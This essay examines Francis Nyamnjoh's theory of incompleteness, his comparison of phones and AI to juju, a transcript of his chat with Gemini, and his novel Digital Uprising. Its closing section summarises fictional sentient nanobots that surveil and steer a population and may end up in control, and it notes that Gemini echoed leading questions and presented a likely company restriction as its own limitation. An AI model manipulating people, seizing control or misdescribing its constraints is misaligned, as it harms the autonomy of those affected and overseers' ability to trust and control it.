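# Francis B. Nyamnjoh on incompleteness, artificial intelligence and human–machine relations

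## The idea of incompleteness and its source in Amos Tutuola's fiction (2015–2017)

The Cameroonian anthropologist Francis B. Nyamnjoh uses "incompleteness" to mean a lack of self-sufficiency. He attributes it to everything, including people, nature, the supernatural and the things people make. He regards it as permanent and normal, and blames much harm, above all colonial rule, on people who believed they had escaped it. The term is unrelated to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Nyamnjoh developed the idea between 2015 and 2017 by reading the Nigerian novelist Amos Tutuola, and has since used it in writing on digital technology and artificial intelligence.

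Nyamnjoh had much of the idea of incompleteness before he found it in Tutuola's fiction. He was born in 1961 in Bum, in the Grassfields of western Cameroon, and grew up among neighbouring kingdoms that traded and intermarried. In the interview *Convivial Scholarship in an Incomplete World*, Mohan and Nyamnjoh (2024) discuss how a king's sons who did not succeed him would leave, make their way elsewhere and return to the palace to celebrate their achievements. Nyamnjoh studied in Yaoundé, took a doctorate in the sociology of communication at Leicester in 1990, and taught in Cameroon and Botswana. From 2003 he ran publications at CODESRIA, the African social science research council in Dakar, and in 2009 he became professor of social anthropology at the University of Cape Town. His earlier books deal with African media, xenophobia in southern Africa and mobile phones. In 2002 he first wrote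 about a Grassfields proverb, "a child is one person's only in the womb", and Nyamnjoh (2021) returns to it in *Being and becoming African as a permanent work in progress*. It means that after birth, others share in making the person.

Tutuola (1920–1997) had about six years of interrupted schooling, trained as a blacksmith and was working as a government messenger when Faber and Faber published *The Palm-Wine Drinkard* in 1952. Its hero loses the man who taps his palm wine and goes looking for him among the dead. Dylan Thomas praised the book, but many educated Nigerians were mortified by its English and suspected that Europeans were laughing at it. Nyamnjoh (2020), in *Amos Tutuola as a quest hero for endogenous Africa*, sides with Tutuola, who freely said that his English was borrowed and asked readers to pay attention to its message.

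### From lack to debt

Nyamnjoh set out the core of the argument in the article *Incompleteness: Frontier Africa and the Currency of Conviviality* (2015), which appeared online nine days after he gave a lecture under the same title. His "frontier Africans" are people who live across several identities at once and build bridges between them. The book *Drinking from the Cosmic Gourd* (March 2017) develops ideas from the article.

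In *Drinking from the Cosmic Gourd*, a lecture that summarises the book, Nyamnjoh (2017) argues that every category by which people sort one another, whether race, class, gender, generation or religion, is incomplete without the rest. He also argues that Africa and the world are incomplete without each other, and that both are incomplete without nature and the supernatural. He later extends the claim to human inventions in *Incompleteness, Mobility and Conviviality*, his 2023 lectures in Frankfurt, and to disciplines, organisations and traditions of knowledge in *Incompleteness as a framework for convivial scholarship and practice in healing* (2024).

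A being that lacks something can look for it elsewhere. Tutuola's characters do this constantly, through relationships with others who are also incomplete and through juju, a West African word for charms and spells that extend a person's powers. Nyamnjoh calls this process activation. It produces potency, his term for the capacity to act effectively. Potency depends on circumstances, so someone who is powerful in one encounter may be helpless in the next. The gains never make anyone self-sufficient, nor should anyone want them to. According to the abstract of the 2015 lecture, published by the Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study (STIAS, 2015), people reach out to others to become more effective, "never as a ploy to becoming complete".

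Nyamnjoh speaks of composite beings, which are made up of what they have taken in from others and have no single fixed self underneath. Because they are made this way, they are indebted to others, and this debt is normal for anyone who has achieved anything. Nyamnjoh (2024), in *Reimagining African scholarship*, a keynote address printed with questions from an earlier audience, gives the everyday example of a student in Bamenda, in the Grassfields, who is invited to take part in a conference in New York. The local library has limited holdings, so the student turns to colleagues who know how such things work. If those colleagues think of success as zero-sum, so that the student's gain must be their loss, they keep their contacts and advice to themselves.

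Nyamnjoh then turns to people who think they owe nothing. He calls their belief the illusion of completeness, the conviction that a person, group, discipline or technology can be finished, self-sufficient or supreme. His usual example is colonial education, which he says taught European languages as pure and superior even though they have borrowed from others throughout their history. Some African families and schools continued to treat them this way. He cites the Nigerian novelist Adaobi Tricia Nwaubani, whose home banned Igbo, her mother tongue, and whose school punished pupils for speaking it. In the lecture on healing, he adds that the illusion shifts the debt onto its victims, so that people whose land, labour or ideas were taken are told that they should be the grateful ones.

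This last step is the weakest as a historical claim. Colonial powers described themselves as complete, and they conquered, but Nyamnjoh does not establish that the self-description drove the conquest. Conquerors may have wanted land and labour and found a story of superiority useful afterwards. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that people who believe their culture owes nothing to others have little reason to bargain with them and a ready excuse not to pay them.

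### The Skull who borrowed a body

The idea of incompleteness comes mostly from a story early in *The Palm-Wine Drinkard*. A king's daughter has turned down every suitor. A Skull, all that remains of a man who once lived, hears of her and decides that a woman so hard to please must want a husband out of the ordinary. He knows that people judge by looks, so he borrows the finest body parts he can find, puts them together and presents himself as what Tutuola calls "the complete gentleman". She follows him at once. On the way back to his own country, he returns each part to its owner until he is a skull again.

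Nyamnjoh has used the Skull to represent several different people. In the 2020 address, the Skulls are Africans whom colonial schooling promised to turn into English gentlemen, and Tutuola is one too, since he borrows English to tell Yoruba stories. Fokwang, reviewing *Drinking from the Cosmic Gourd*, compares the gentleman to the imported ready-made clothes that fathers bought in the 1970s and 1980s to show that they had succeeded. Fokwang reads completeness as a temporary illusion, because the gentleman has to return every part. By the 2024 keynote, the Skull has become a man of integrity who honours his obligations. Nyamnjoh says that he means the metaphor to be flexible and that listeners may substitute characters as they see fit. Because the story accommodates so many roles, it illustrates the theory well but cannot count as evidence for it.

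The keynote also contains a variant in which the Skull wins the princess and then refuses to return what he borrowed, insisting that his lenders owe him. He harms the people whose generosity made his success possible, and he endangers the practice of lending on which he relied. For a modern audience, Nyamnjoh imagines him becoming a football star with Lionel Messi's leg and then keeping it. Nyamnjoh objects to keeping the borrowed parts and reversing the debt, not to the borrowing or the splendour, since the honest Skull acquired the same body in the same way.

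Yet Nyamnjoh does not always require that borrowed things be returned. When a questioner asked what returning the enhancements would mean for a scholar, he replied that what people borrow "need not be returned, but circulated", and named privatisation, monopoly and immobility as the dangers. This loosens the moral considerably. The first owner of an idea loses little when it circulates, because they still have it, but someone who lends a leg has the same complaint whether the Skull keeps it or passes it on to someone else. Nyamnjoh says that circulation needs an understanding among everyone concerned, but he does not say how they would reach it or what happens when one of them refuses. Tutuola's own Skull is stricter, since he rents the parts and pays the rent when he returns them.

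Another questioner asked how the princess felt. The Skull has settled with his lenders, but he deceived her by courting her with a borrowed face. Nyamnjoh answers that her gullibility is a reminder to look beyond superficial charm, which puts the burden on the person deceived. In the novel, the Skull's family then holds her captive until the Drinkard frees her, but the keynote's retelling omits this episode. Nyamnjoh's ethics of debt deals far better with what a borrower owes his lenders than with what he owes the person he borrowed to impress.

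### Conviviality and Ubuntu

Nyamnjoh uses "conviviality" to mean the way people live and work together once they accept that they are incomplete. He defines it as recognising and providing for their incompleteness, and says it favours repairing relationships over breaking them off. It includes virtues such as tolerance, hospitality and trust. In scholarship, it means working across disciplines and with people outside universities, without expecting a final answer.

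Most of this would fit any account of getting along, but Nyamnjoh says that other interpretations of conviviality "assume completeness". He does not name them, but two communities sharing a town can illustrate the difference. If each community is complete in itself, conviviality amounts to good manners, and the two could separate unchanged. If each is composite, both already have words, relatives and habits taken from the other, and would lose part of themselves by separating. Conviviality of this kind changes the parties and depends on their willingness to be changed, which is why one listener asked whether it can work when only one side practises it.

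Nyamnjoh applies the same test to decolonial thinkers. He shares their aim of dismantling colonial structures in knowledge but doubts that a complete break is possible. He asks whether anyone can undo the schooling that formed them, even after earning a doctorate in coloniality. As an example, he points to CODESRIA, which had spent years building up an African perspective in the social sciences when *Engendering African Social Sciences* (1997) showed how far male voices dominated it. The anthropologist Mamadou Diawara, who commends the Frankfurt lectures, reads them as a warning that decolonisers risk replacing one illusion of completeness with another.

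Nyamnjoh connects incompleteness with Ubuntu, the southern African idea that one is a person through other persons. In the keynote he presents the Skull's dependence on his lenders as a reminder of Ubuntu. Both ideas deny that a person comes ready-made, but incompleteness is broader than the Ubuntu formula because it also applies to languages, medical systems, inventions and spirits. In the interview, Mohan and Nyamnjoh discuss every human being as a composite of relationships with other humans, with non-humans and with the supernatural. Nyamnjoh also puts more weight on movement. Tutuola's heroes become who they are mostly by meeting strangers in the bush, and Nyamnjoh expects even a passing stranger to benefit from the ties people have built at home.

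### Observation, definition or advice

The statement "everything is incomplete" can be a factual claim, a definition or a recommendation about how to live. Nyamnjoh moves between these uses without saying so, although each needs a different kind of support.

If the sentence is read as a report of what people in West and Central Africa believe, ordinary evidence can support it, and Nyamnjoh has some. Tutuola spent his annual leave in his village with a reel-to-reel tape recorder, buying palm wine for guests who competed to tell the best story, so the novels draw on more than one man's imagination. Nyamnjoh compares them with customs from the Grassfields, and in the interview he describes patients who combine clinic medicine with indigenous healing because they don't want to rely on only one. These patients may simply be prudent, since people can want a second opinion without holding a theory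 of incompleteness. The material makes it credible that the outlook is common in the places he knows, but his statement that such stories are commonplace across the continent claims much more than this evidence supports.

The claim that everything is incomplete is plausible as a description of the world in one sense, since it would be hard to name a language, a scholar or a school of medicine that developed without borrowing. But dependence comes in degrees, and the claim doesn't specify how much one thing relies on another or how much stability a composite being needs. Lategan, in *“Incompleteness” and the Quest for Multiple Identities in South Africa*, accepts Nyamnjoh's approach for complex and diverse societies but holds that forming a singular identity is a necessary stage in each person's development. If Lategan is right, people need some provisional wholeness before they can borrow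 fruitfully, and a theory that treats every sense of a unified self as an illusion omits this stage.

The claim that everyone and everything is incomplete is safest as a definition. If "complete" means needing nothing from anyone or anything, then no person or invention qualifies, and no discovery could show otherwise. But this definition does not distinguish between cases. Coloniser and colonised are equally incomplete, and so are the Skull who pays and the Skull who steals. They differ in how they treat their lenders. The theory's moral force therefore comes from the idea of debt, which needs its own argument, because it is possible to depend on something without owing it anything, as everyone depends on the sun. A pupil whom a colonial school punished for speaking Igbo depends on the English she learned there, but Nyamnjoh would certainly not say that she owes the school for it.

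Nyamnjoh gives two reasons for the advice. People who hoard what helped them succeed deny others the same chance, and they also stagnate, because new ideas come from encounters. Both reasons are about consequences and could fail in a particular case. A monopolist, for example, may do very well. The advice also conflicts with human nature as he describes it. The description of the Frankfurt lectures refers to an "instinct for and obsession with completeness", and in the keynote Nyamnjoh grants that humans are "wired for a sense of completeness, even if fleeting". People can crave a completeness they lack, so this is consistent with his claim that they are incomplete. But if the craving is built in, telling people that they are incomplete will not be enough to make them generous, and he has little to say about the rules or institutions that might.

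The advice also has limits in matters of knowledge. Fokwang, writing during the Covid-19 pandemic, draws from the book the lesson that popular explanations of the virus, including the theory that 5G caused it, have a place in debates about how and what people know. They may deserve a place as things to study and answer, but that does not make them partial truths to be combined with virology. Nyamnjoh guards against this mistake by asking that convivial scholarship be critical and evidence-based, and that it dismiss no view in advance. Evidence is needed because the virologist's account and the 5G theory are both incomplete, so incompleteness alone cannot show that the 5G theory is false.

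## Digital technology as juju (2020–2023)

Nyamnjoh applied incompleteness to digital technology in *ICTs as Juju* (2020), a short essay for *Global Dialogue*, the magazine of the International Sociological Association. The essay likens information and communication technologies (ICTs), such as phones, computers and the internet, to juju, his rough translation of various local names in West and Central Africa. He suggests that scholars of digital culture could learn from a region that has long thought about how someone can be in several places at once, and that people who dismiss juju as witchcraft might notice that the phones they carry are something like it.

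He made the same argument in a keynote at the University of Ghana, to an Africa conference of the International Communication Association (ICA). The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reported murmurs and laughter when he told the audience that juju was not much different from today's technology. He also objected to Africans having to learn about information technology from other cultures. In his view, Africa's technological development suffered because encounters with the West so easily led people to label juju primitive or satanic. This claim about historical causes would need examples of skills or inventions that the label suppressed, which a likeness between charms and phones does not provide.

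### Present while absent

Nyamnjoh's argument starts with the body, which he calls potentially a person's first juju. A well-trained body can do extraordinary things, but it eventually faces a task beyond its strength. The person then looks for something extra, which in the case of juju usually comes from a clairvoyant or other spiritual expert. People who do this seek the godlike ability to know everything, do anything and be everywhere.

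This ambition fits awkwardly with a philosophy that warns against wanting to be complete. Nyamnjoh answers that extensions frustrate the ambition because they work only partly and some of the time, their users have not mastered them, and some undo the gains a person thought they had made. Acquiring a new power therefore also means learning about a new weakness.

Juju and digital devices are alike mainly because both allow people to be "present even in their absence and absent even in their presence". Nyamnjoh illustrates presence in absence with diviners in Cameroon, who use computers, phones and tablets to summon relatives living abroad and make them answer for the troubles of the family at home. He gives no example of absence in presence, but a parent absorbed in a phone at the dinner table would be one.

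Juju practitioners use smartphones alongside their older equipment, which some people call "African electronics", to attend to clients in distant towns and on other continents. They evidently see no conflict between the two. According to the Global Dialogue essay, a Google search for marabouts, as many French speakers call such diviners and healers, turns up offices, agents and telephone numbers in France, Canada and Belgium.

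### The drummer in the bush

Nyamnjoh devotes a section to the harmful side of juju and asks in the heading whether it is a necessary evil. He introduces the underlying idea earlier in the essay with a proverb from Chinua Achebe's novel *Arrow of God*, which says that when a little bird dances on the path, its drummer must be in the bush nearby. Similarly, someone using a device seems to act alone, while a person out of sight shapes what they do.

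Nyamnjoh calls the growing powers of software designers disturbing. He compares these designers, and the people who make spyware, to a spirit medium in the bush who drums clients and protégés into frenzies of overindulgence in full view of others. Hackers can install spyware on a phone remotely, read everything on it, including encrypted messages, and operate its microphone and camera without the owner's knowledge.

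This comparison fits spyware only loosely. The medium's clients know whom they are dealing with, and everyone can see them dance, whereas the target of spyware did not ask for it and may behave exactly as before while a stranger listens. The image better suits social media, which people open willingly and which can prompt them to make a show of themselves. Elsewhere in the essay, Nyamnjoh complains that the new technologies encourage narcissism and keeping up appearances.

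He also says that the more powerful a person's juju, the better their chances of perceiving hidden things and of controlling other people and events, and that they can combine several jujus for greater effect. A drone lets its user act on people from far away, "for good or bad, in love or in hate". So the same kind of power lets a migrant comfort a parent at home and an enemy attack from a safe distance.

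A later example shows how information adds to this control. In the 2024 keynote on African scholarship, Nyamnjoh imagines Tutuola's Skull, who borrowed a body to win a princess, using social media and dating apps to study her preferences before deciding which parts to borrow. He presents this mainly as a story about self-improvement and fluid identity, though the princess might consider it surveillance.

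Nyamnjoh argues in the 2020 essay that because juju is everywhere, power is not concentrated in a few hands and "comes and goes, often without warning". This does not follow, because nearly everyone can own a phone while a handful of companies write the software that runs on it. His own remarks about software designers also suggest that power is concentrated. He could answer that spyware makers are incomplete too, since they rely on paying customers and on flaws in other people's products, and could lose their position overnight. That would make their power insecure without spreading it more widely.

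Nyamnjoh wants to keep juju because, he says, life without it would be routine and societies would lose the ability to reinvent themselves. He recommends a disposition to "take the outside in and the inside out", but does not say who should restrain the drummer.

### Charge, airtime and data

The essay points out that juju often needs a complicated network of connections to work properly, and that phones and computers may likewise fail just when their owners need them most. Nyamnjoh regards this as a useful check on pride. In the 2024 keynote, Nyamnjoh gives the example of a smartphone, which is useless without a charge however many apps it holds, as people discover when the power goes out. Even with a charged battery, the owner still needs airtime and data to reach anyone.

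The phone overcomes distance by making its owner dependent in new ways. Someone who walks to a neighbour's house needs no electricity company or network operator. Once they do their business by phone they need both, and going back to walking becomes harder as other people come to expect instant replies. The comparison is most useful here because it explains how a device can increase what a person can do and also make them easier to cut off.

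Nyamnjoh uses the example for a more cheerful purpose. The phone stands for a scholar. Conversation drains its battery but charges the other person, who shares what they know in return. One questioner asked what happens if the charging drains the battery completely. Nyamnjoh replied by discussing inequality in academic life and the difficulties of CODESRIA, the research council where he once worked, and did not return to the phone.

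The objection deserved a direct answer, because mutual charging leaves out the network operator. Two friends on a call may well enrich each other, but the operator collects money from both and can do without either of them far more easily than they can do without the network. The example would have the same gap if applied to AI. A person who relies on a chatbot needs the company that runs it to keep its computers powered and keep offering the service, while the company hardly needs that person. Nyamnjoh does not draw this consequence in the essay or the keynote, but his account of extensions implies it.

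### From one item in a list to a cause of ambivalence

The 2020 essay mentions AI once, in a list of a dozen or so technologies of self-extension that includes photos, books, electricity, washing machines and nuclear weapons. The list is too broad to show much about AI, since a washing machine neither makes anyone present at a distance nor helps anyone control other people. It does show that in 2020 Nyamnjoh saw no need to treat AI as a special case.

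By June 2023 Nyamnjoh was naming AI as a source of unease. He gave that year's Jensen Memorial Lectures at Goethe University in Frankfurt, and the third of the four, on 19 June, had the same title as the essay. In the abstracts for the series, he asks how African ideas of incompleteness might inform "our growing ambivalence" about rapid advances in digital technologies, particularly AI. In the same sentence, he asks this about migrants and strangers who knock at doors that citizens regard as their own. The pairing suggests that he sees AI as another newcomer to be met with some openness. But migrants have needs and claims of their own, and he does not say in the abstracts whether AI has any.

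The abstract for the juju lecture repeats much of the essay, but Nyamnjoh changes the world of "infinite possibilities" he had associated with juju in 2020 to one of "infinite possibilities and impossibilities". He adds that humans are present in things and things in humans. A phone can illustrate both ideas. It contains its designers' decisions and its owner's photographs, while the owner has stopped memorising telephone numbers because the phone stores them.

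From this he argues against basing relations between humans and digital technologies on dichotomies or on zero-sum "superpower games of conquest, superiority and hierarchies". He is referring to people and their technologies, not to rival states such as the United States and China, and he rejects the idea that one must master the other. But being present in each other does not rule out mastery. Colonial schools made English part of their pupils, as Nyamnjoh often points out, and the pupils remained subordinate. People and machines could also be thoroughly entangled and still form a hierarchy, so his advice against superpower games needs reasons beyond the entanglement.

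Nyamnjoh revised and updated the lectures and published them as a book in December 2023, although scholars usually date it 2024. In his table of contents, the juju lecture runs from page 85 to page 182, almost as long as the other three lectures together. In an endorsement that appears in the Frobenius Institute's *Publication of the Ad. E. Jensen Lecture 2023*, Mamadou Diawara recommends the book's tradition of self-extension for "this anxious age of artificial intelligence".

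Two passages from the printed lecture appear in *The illusion of limitlessness* (Igboin, 2025), an article on religion and transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology. One, from page 145, describes an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that even their creators cannot understand or reliably control. Igboin credits the words to Nyamnjoh, but they match an open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The quotation is good evidence that the lecture discusses the fear of losing control of AI, but not that Nyamnjoh shares it, since he may have quoted the warning in order to question it.

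The other passage, from page 134, says that humans can be present in many places at once and can see, feel, smell and hear things that are not ordinarily tangible or visible. Igboin uses it to distinguish human intelligence from that of machines. In the 2020 essay, however, Nyamnjoh says that people perceive intangible things better when they have stronger juju, and he counts digital devices as juju. If people owe this capacity partly to their devices, it is a poor basis for distinguishing them from machines.

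### What "juju" adds to "tool"

In ICA's *Francis Nyamnjoh theorizing incompleteness, mobility, belonging, and conviviality from the Global South*, a podcast interview with the media scholar Herman Wasserman, Nyamnjoh calls technologies both "activators" and "mechanisms or tools for extending ourselves". He adds that their purpose is to make social life possible.

"Juju" still conveys several things that "tool" tends to leave out. Unlike a hammer, which its owner can understand and use without anyone's cooperation, juju comes from a specialist whose methods the buyer may not understand. It can also act on people who are unaware of it, and it may meet a stronger juju. All of this is true of a smartphone. An article in The Conversation about cyber scammers in Côte d'Ivoire makes a similar comparison, observing that invisible agents that most people barely understand now follow them everywhere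 and record their purchases and conversations.

The word "infrastructure" also conveys dependence on distant companies, without appealing to magic, and an engineer would find it more precise. But it is worse at conveying the mixed feelings of someone who wants a thing and has reason to fear its maker. Nyamnjoh's term, "juju", conveys both the desire and the suspicion, which probably makes it more useful for describing how people live with technology than for explaining how the technology works.

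### Agent or extension

The 2020 essay treats AI more as an extension of people who act than as something that acts for itself. People "draw agency" from their jujus, and the drone lets its user act without being present. The essay does recognise non-human agents, since people acquire magical objects partly to cope with the "whims and caprices" of natural and supernatural forces, but Nyamnjoh puts AI among the objects, not the forces.

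Other parts of his thought make the distinction harder to draw. If the body is already a juju, there is never a user without extensions. In the interview on convivial scholarship, Mohan and Nyamnjoh discuss how the boundaries between the self and non-humans dissolve in Tutuola's fiction. On this view, a trader, a phone and the contacts in it, for example, act as a whole, and it would be a mistake to ask which of them is the agent.

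That is a fair description of the trader's working day, but it is less helpful for deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong. If a drone kills the wrong person, the composite includes a pilot, a commander, a manufacturer and software, and their presence in one another does not settle who is to blame. Nyamnjoh's idea of debt could help, because it concerns who owes what to whom. He would first have to say whether a machine can owe anything or whether its debts always belong to the people who make and use it.

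AI is also harder to describe as an extension of its user than a piloted drone is. Someone who gives an AI system a goal and lets it work out the steps may get actions they neither chose nor foresaw. The closest case in the essay is an extension that its user has not mastered, but there the shortcoming is the user's. The essay has no category for an object that works out for itself how to reach a goal. The open letter's phrase "digital minds" implies something much closer to an agent, which fits badly with a list that places AI beside washing machines.

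### A charm and a machine that works

Nyamnjoh treats failure at the crucial moment as something phones and charms have in common, but this overlooks the obvious difference that only a phone's failures reliably help people build a better one. When a phone fails, a technician can find and fix the flat battery or broken mast, and an engineer can measure how often such faults occur. When a charm fails, its maker can blame the user or a rival's stronger charm, and it is hard to see what would prove the maker wrong. A phone will also connect a caller who does not believe in it.

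Nyamnjoh could reply that he is describing what people do with juju and makes no claim about physics. He writes in the essay that people use it to influence, persuade and control others, and a charm can do that among people who fear it even if it has no other effect. This defends the comparison for influence but not for presence at a distance, where the comparison matters most.

For Nyamnjoh, the diviners use both phones and charms because no single means is enough. But their habits suggest that they know the two do different things. If a charm could reach a cousin in Belgium as dependably as a phone does, they would have little use for the phone. They seem to use the phone to reach people and divination to explain troubles.

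The difference matters most for the threats that worry Nyamnjoh. Spyware often gets into a phone through a flaw that engineers can find and fix. Someone who thinks of spyware as drumming from the bush will rightly be suspicious of what they cannot see, and will want a stronger juju for protection. Nyamnjoh would count both a software update and an amulet as juju, and the comparison gives the phone's owner no reason to choose the update.

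## Nyamnjoh's encounters with chatbots (2024 onwards)

On the morning of 4 November 2024, Nyamnjoh, who had already written about digital technology, put questions to Google's chatbot, Gemini. The news site Pan African Visions published the exchange the same day. *The Paradox of Powerful Weakness* (Nyamnjoh 2024) reproduces the conversation with a short introduction but no commentary. The exchange is his most direct engagement with AI, although nearly all the words are Gemini's.

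### Seven turns with Gemini

Nyamnjoh began by asking Gemini how it was. It replied that it was doing well and that it has no emotions or feelings. He then asked whether there are days when it malfunctions and, if so, whether the malfunction is programmed. Nyamnjoh points out that juju sometimes fails its user, and the first half of his question applies this point to a chatbot. In the second half he is looking for the drummer in the bush, because a programmed failure is somebody's decision. Gemini blamed flaws in its training data, its lack of real-world understanding and the ambiguity of language, said these were not intentional, and called itself "a work in progress".

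Nyamnjoh liked the phrase and added "permanent" to it. He asked whether Gemini would be comfortable as "a permanent work in progress", and what that would mean for its potential to become all-powerful. He had used the longer phrase in the title of his 2021 article on being African, and in his interview with Mohan, recorded seven weeks before the chat, he applied it to everything. Nyamnjoh means by it that a thing never stops needing others, but Gemini's reply accepted the description on the grounds that there would always be room for improvement, and added that continuous learning kept its potential open-ended. Constant improvement is compatible with dominance, since a chess program can keep improving while beating every human player. The reply therefore adopted the wording of incompleteness without the need for others that would limit Gemini's power, and Nyamnjoh did not pursue the difference.

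When Nyamnjoh asked about becoming all-powerful, Gemini replied mostly with questions, including what the term would mean and what ethical problems it would raise. He told it to answer those two itself, which is the closest he came to pressing it. Gemini discussed knowledge, creation and control, and described limits to each. It said it could process facts, for example, but that wisdom and intuition were harder to grasp. It left out being everywhere, the power that matters most in Nyamnjoh's comparison of technology with juju. This is also the power a chatbot comes closest to having, since many people can talk to it at once. Gemini then redefined "all-powerful" as making the most of its powers within ethical boundaries, which avoids the question of how much power it would have. The ethical problems it listed were bias, decisions nobody can explain, lost jobs and autonomous weapons.

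Nyamnjoh next asked which ideas of power Gemini was most comfortable with, and which ones characterise its designer, owner, user and consumer. For itself, Gemini chose information, creativity and efficiency. It associated the designer with creation and control, the owner with ownership and utility, the user with access, and the consumer, whom it took to benefit more passively from its output, with convenience. This is the best question in the chat, because it looks for the drummer behind a particular machine and distinguishes several people who might be responsible for what the machine does. The reply is bland. Gemini said what its owner "probably" thinks and did not name Google.

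Nyamnjoh's list leaves out the people who wrote the text that chatbots are trained on, although by his own theory they belong there. A chatbot gets its fluency from their writing, much as Tutuola's Skull got his body by borrowing parts from others. Nyamnjoh did not ask about these writers or what they are owed. They come up only indirectly, when Gemini's explanation of its malfunctions includes its training data as a source of bias and error.

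Nyamnjoh next asked the question behind the chat's title, whether there is power in weakness and weakness in power. On his theory the answer to both is yes, because weakness makes people turn to one another and no power is reliable. Gemini also answered yes, but on the grounds that admitting its limitations could foster trust and that its shortcomings show researchers what to work on. On this view weakness is useful largely because engineers can remove it. Gemini's examples of weakness in power were misuse, over-reliance and a lack of accountability, which mostly endanger people other than those who hold the power. Nyamnjoh's example of a smartphone with a flat battery is better, because the powerful thing itself stops working.

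Finally, he asked how Gemini would discuss power in relation to the US presidential election, which was the next day. Gemini declined to answer, saying that it could make mistakes and was still perfecting how it discusses elections and politics, and suggested Google Search. Nyamnjoh had worked on the subject himself. Osha's *Francis B Nyamnjoh and the pleasant ironies of conviviality* quotes him on the similarities he saw between Cecil Rhodes and Donald Trump, whose populism he set out to understand through citizenship, incompleteness and mobility.

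Gemini had already given many long answers about power, so the refusal reads like a stock message that Google had attached to the topic. If so, it is a better answer to the question about programmed malfunctions than Gemini's earlier reply. Google had good reason to be careful on the eve of a vote, but the message presents what was probably the company's decision as a gap in Gemini's learning, then refers the user to another Google product. Nyamnjoh let the conversation end there.

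### An agreeable witness

Nyamnjoh mostly asks Gemini leading questions in the chat. His only statements are that he likes the idea of a work in progress, that the answers are interesting and that it was nice chatting. His questions introduce permanence, the prospect of becoming all-powerful and the paradox of weakness, and Gemini develops each idea in the direction he suggests.

Developers train chatbots to be helpful and to speak cautiously about their own abilities, so a modest answer is to be expected whether or not the system has any grasp of its limits. Gemini might have agreed just as readily if Nyamnjoh had asked whether it looked forward to being finished. He did not ask the opposite question, repeat the conversation or take his questions to another chatbot. Any of these would have helped show whether Gemini had a stable way of describing itself or was echoing him.

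The subtitle of the chat, "An AI's Perspective", therefore overstates what it offers. Gemini denies having feelings, then writes that it is comfortable with some kinds of power and thrives on information. Its remarks about what is difficult for AI apply, at best, to a version that Google replaced long ago.

The chat is much better evidence of how Nyamnjoh approaches an AI. He greets it, asks what it would be comfortable with and lets it interpret itself. This fits his Frankfurt abstracts, in which he mentioned AI alongside strangers knocking at the door. The chat probably does not amount to conviviality in his sense, in which an encounter changes both parties, since nothing in the text suggests that either changed their view.

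His courtesy may also have made him less critical. His warning about superficial charm, which he draws from the Skull's princess, applies here because a chatbot can charm people by being modest. Gemini's replies included the claim that openness about its weaknesses could foster trust. A system that people trust has more influence over them, which would make those weaknesses powerful in a more worrying sense than the one Nyamnjoh discussed with it.

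### Advice to African scholars

Nyamnjoh is more openly favourable to AI in his keynote on African scholarship, written for a colloquium in Bloemfontein in August 2024. He makes these remarks in his printed answers to the audience of an earlier lecture, given at a workshop in 2022. He evidently revised the answers, since one mentions that the Kenyan publisher Henry Chakava died in 2024, so they probably reflect his views in that year.

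In one answer, Nyamnjoh updates Tutuola's Skull, who now studies the princess through dating apps and can borrow non-human parts. If she wants a humanoid or a cyborg, Nyamnjoh sees no reason why the Skull should not become one, and if she cares about climate change, the Skull might add something from the natural world. Tutuola's Skull relied on people's general tendency to judge by looks, whereas the new one adapts himself to one woman's tastes. Nyamnjoh does not mention AI here, but a chatbot with information about her preferences could tailor its appeal in the same way without borrowing a body.

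In an answer about combining many kinds of knowledge, Nyamnjoh says scholars should emulate ChatGPT's "effortless navigation of information networks" while keeping a critical eye on its limitations, which he does not specify. In the same answer, he warns scholars against rushing to conclusions, quoting a proverb from the forest regions of Cameroon about the immense effort and patience needed to cook an elephant. His advice to emulate ChatGPT fits badly with that proverb.

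ChatGPT is also an odd model for convivial scholarship because Nyamnjoh wants scholars to acknowledge the people who helped form their ideas. A chatbot can blend what it has absorbed from thousands of writers into a smooth paragraph that names none of them. Scholars could sensibly copy its range, but copying its way of writing would hide how much they owe to others.

His most practical proposal concerns Lovedale Press in South Africa, which dates from 1823 and pioneered publishing in isiXhosa. It published Black authors and trained Black South Africans in printing and bookbinding, but it went bankrupt and stopped publishing in 2015. The Thabo Mbeki Foundation and several universities are trying to revive it, and Nyamnjoh suggests, without elaborating, that they hold their consultations "in conversation with AI". By 1977, Chakava had identified the obstacles to publishing in African languages,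 including variation within languages, the lack of standard spelling and a shortage of authors, editors and readers. AI might help an editor with spelling or layout, but it cannot supply buyers for the books.

The proposal also raises a question of ownership. In his tribute *Henry Chakava*, Nyamnjoh praises Chakava for acquiring Heinemann East Africa, the first time a Kenyan publisher had taken over a multinational house in Kenya. If Lovedale's revival came to depend on a foreign company's chatbot, some control over publishing could go back abroad. A company might also value the press's old isiXhosa books as training data. Nyamnjoh's ideas about debt suggest that Lovedale should agree on what it would get in return before handing them over, but he does not discuss this.

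### Nanobots in Mimboland

Nyamnjoh's fiction is much more suspicious of intelligent machines. His satirical novel *Digital Uprising* (2024) is set in the fictional African country of Mimboland, where President Longstay has held power for more than six decades. Longstay fakes his own death to tighten his grip, unaware that his daughter Liberté is leading a revolt through social media and a clandestine network, the Liquid Army. According to *The Resilient Voice of Postcolonial African Literature* (The Helsinki Notebooks, 2026), he rules by propaganda and surveillance, and the rebels use hacking and nanotechnology to expose his crimes.

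Their allies include Lovebots and nanobots. The publisher, Langaa, which Nyamnjoh co-founded, describes the nanobots as sentient, so they are AI in the ordinary sense. In *Nyamnjoh's Digital Uprising* (2024), a review of the novel for Pan African Visions, Effiom Mbong explains that the nanobots first appear as tools of surveillance and manipulation and later nudge the population towards defiance and ethical behaviour. Mbong finds this troubling even when the intentions seem good. A citizen of Mimboland would have trouble telling whether the people had wanted freedom themselves or the machines had steered them into wanting it.

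Longstay falls, but the nanobots remain. Liberté is tempted by the control they offer, and their makers, the Architects of Change, have to face consequences they did not foresee. She is like a revolutionary who has inherited the old regime's secret police. Her good character is a poor safeguard, because the next president may lack it.

At the end of the novel, nobody is sure what the nanobots want, so they may themselves be in control, unlike any device in the juju essay. Nyamnjoh can therefore imagine AI as an agent as well as an extension of its user.

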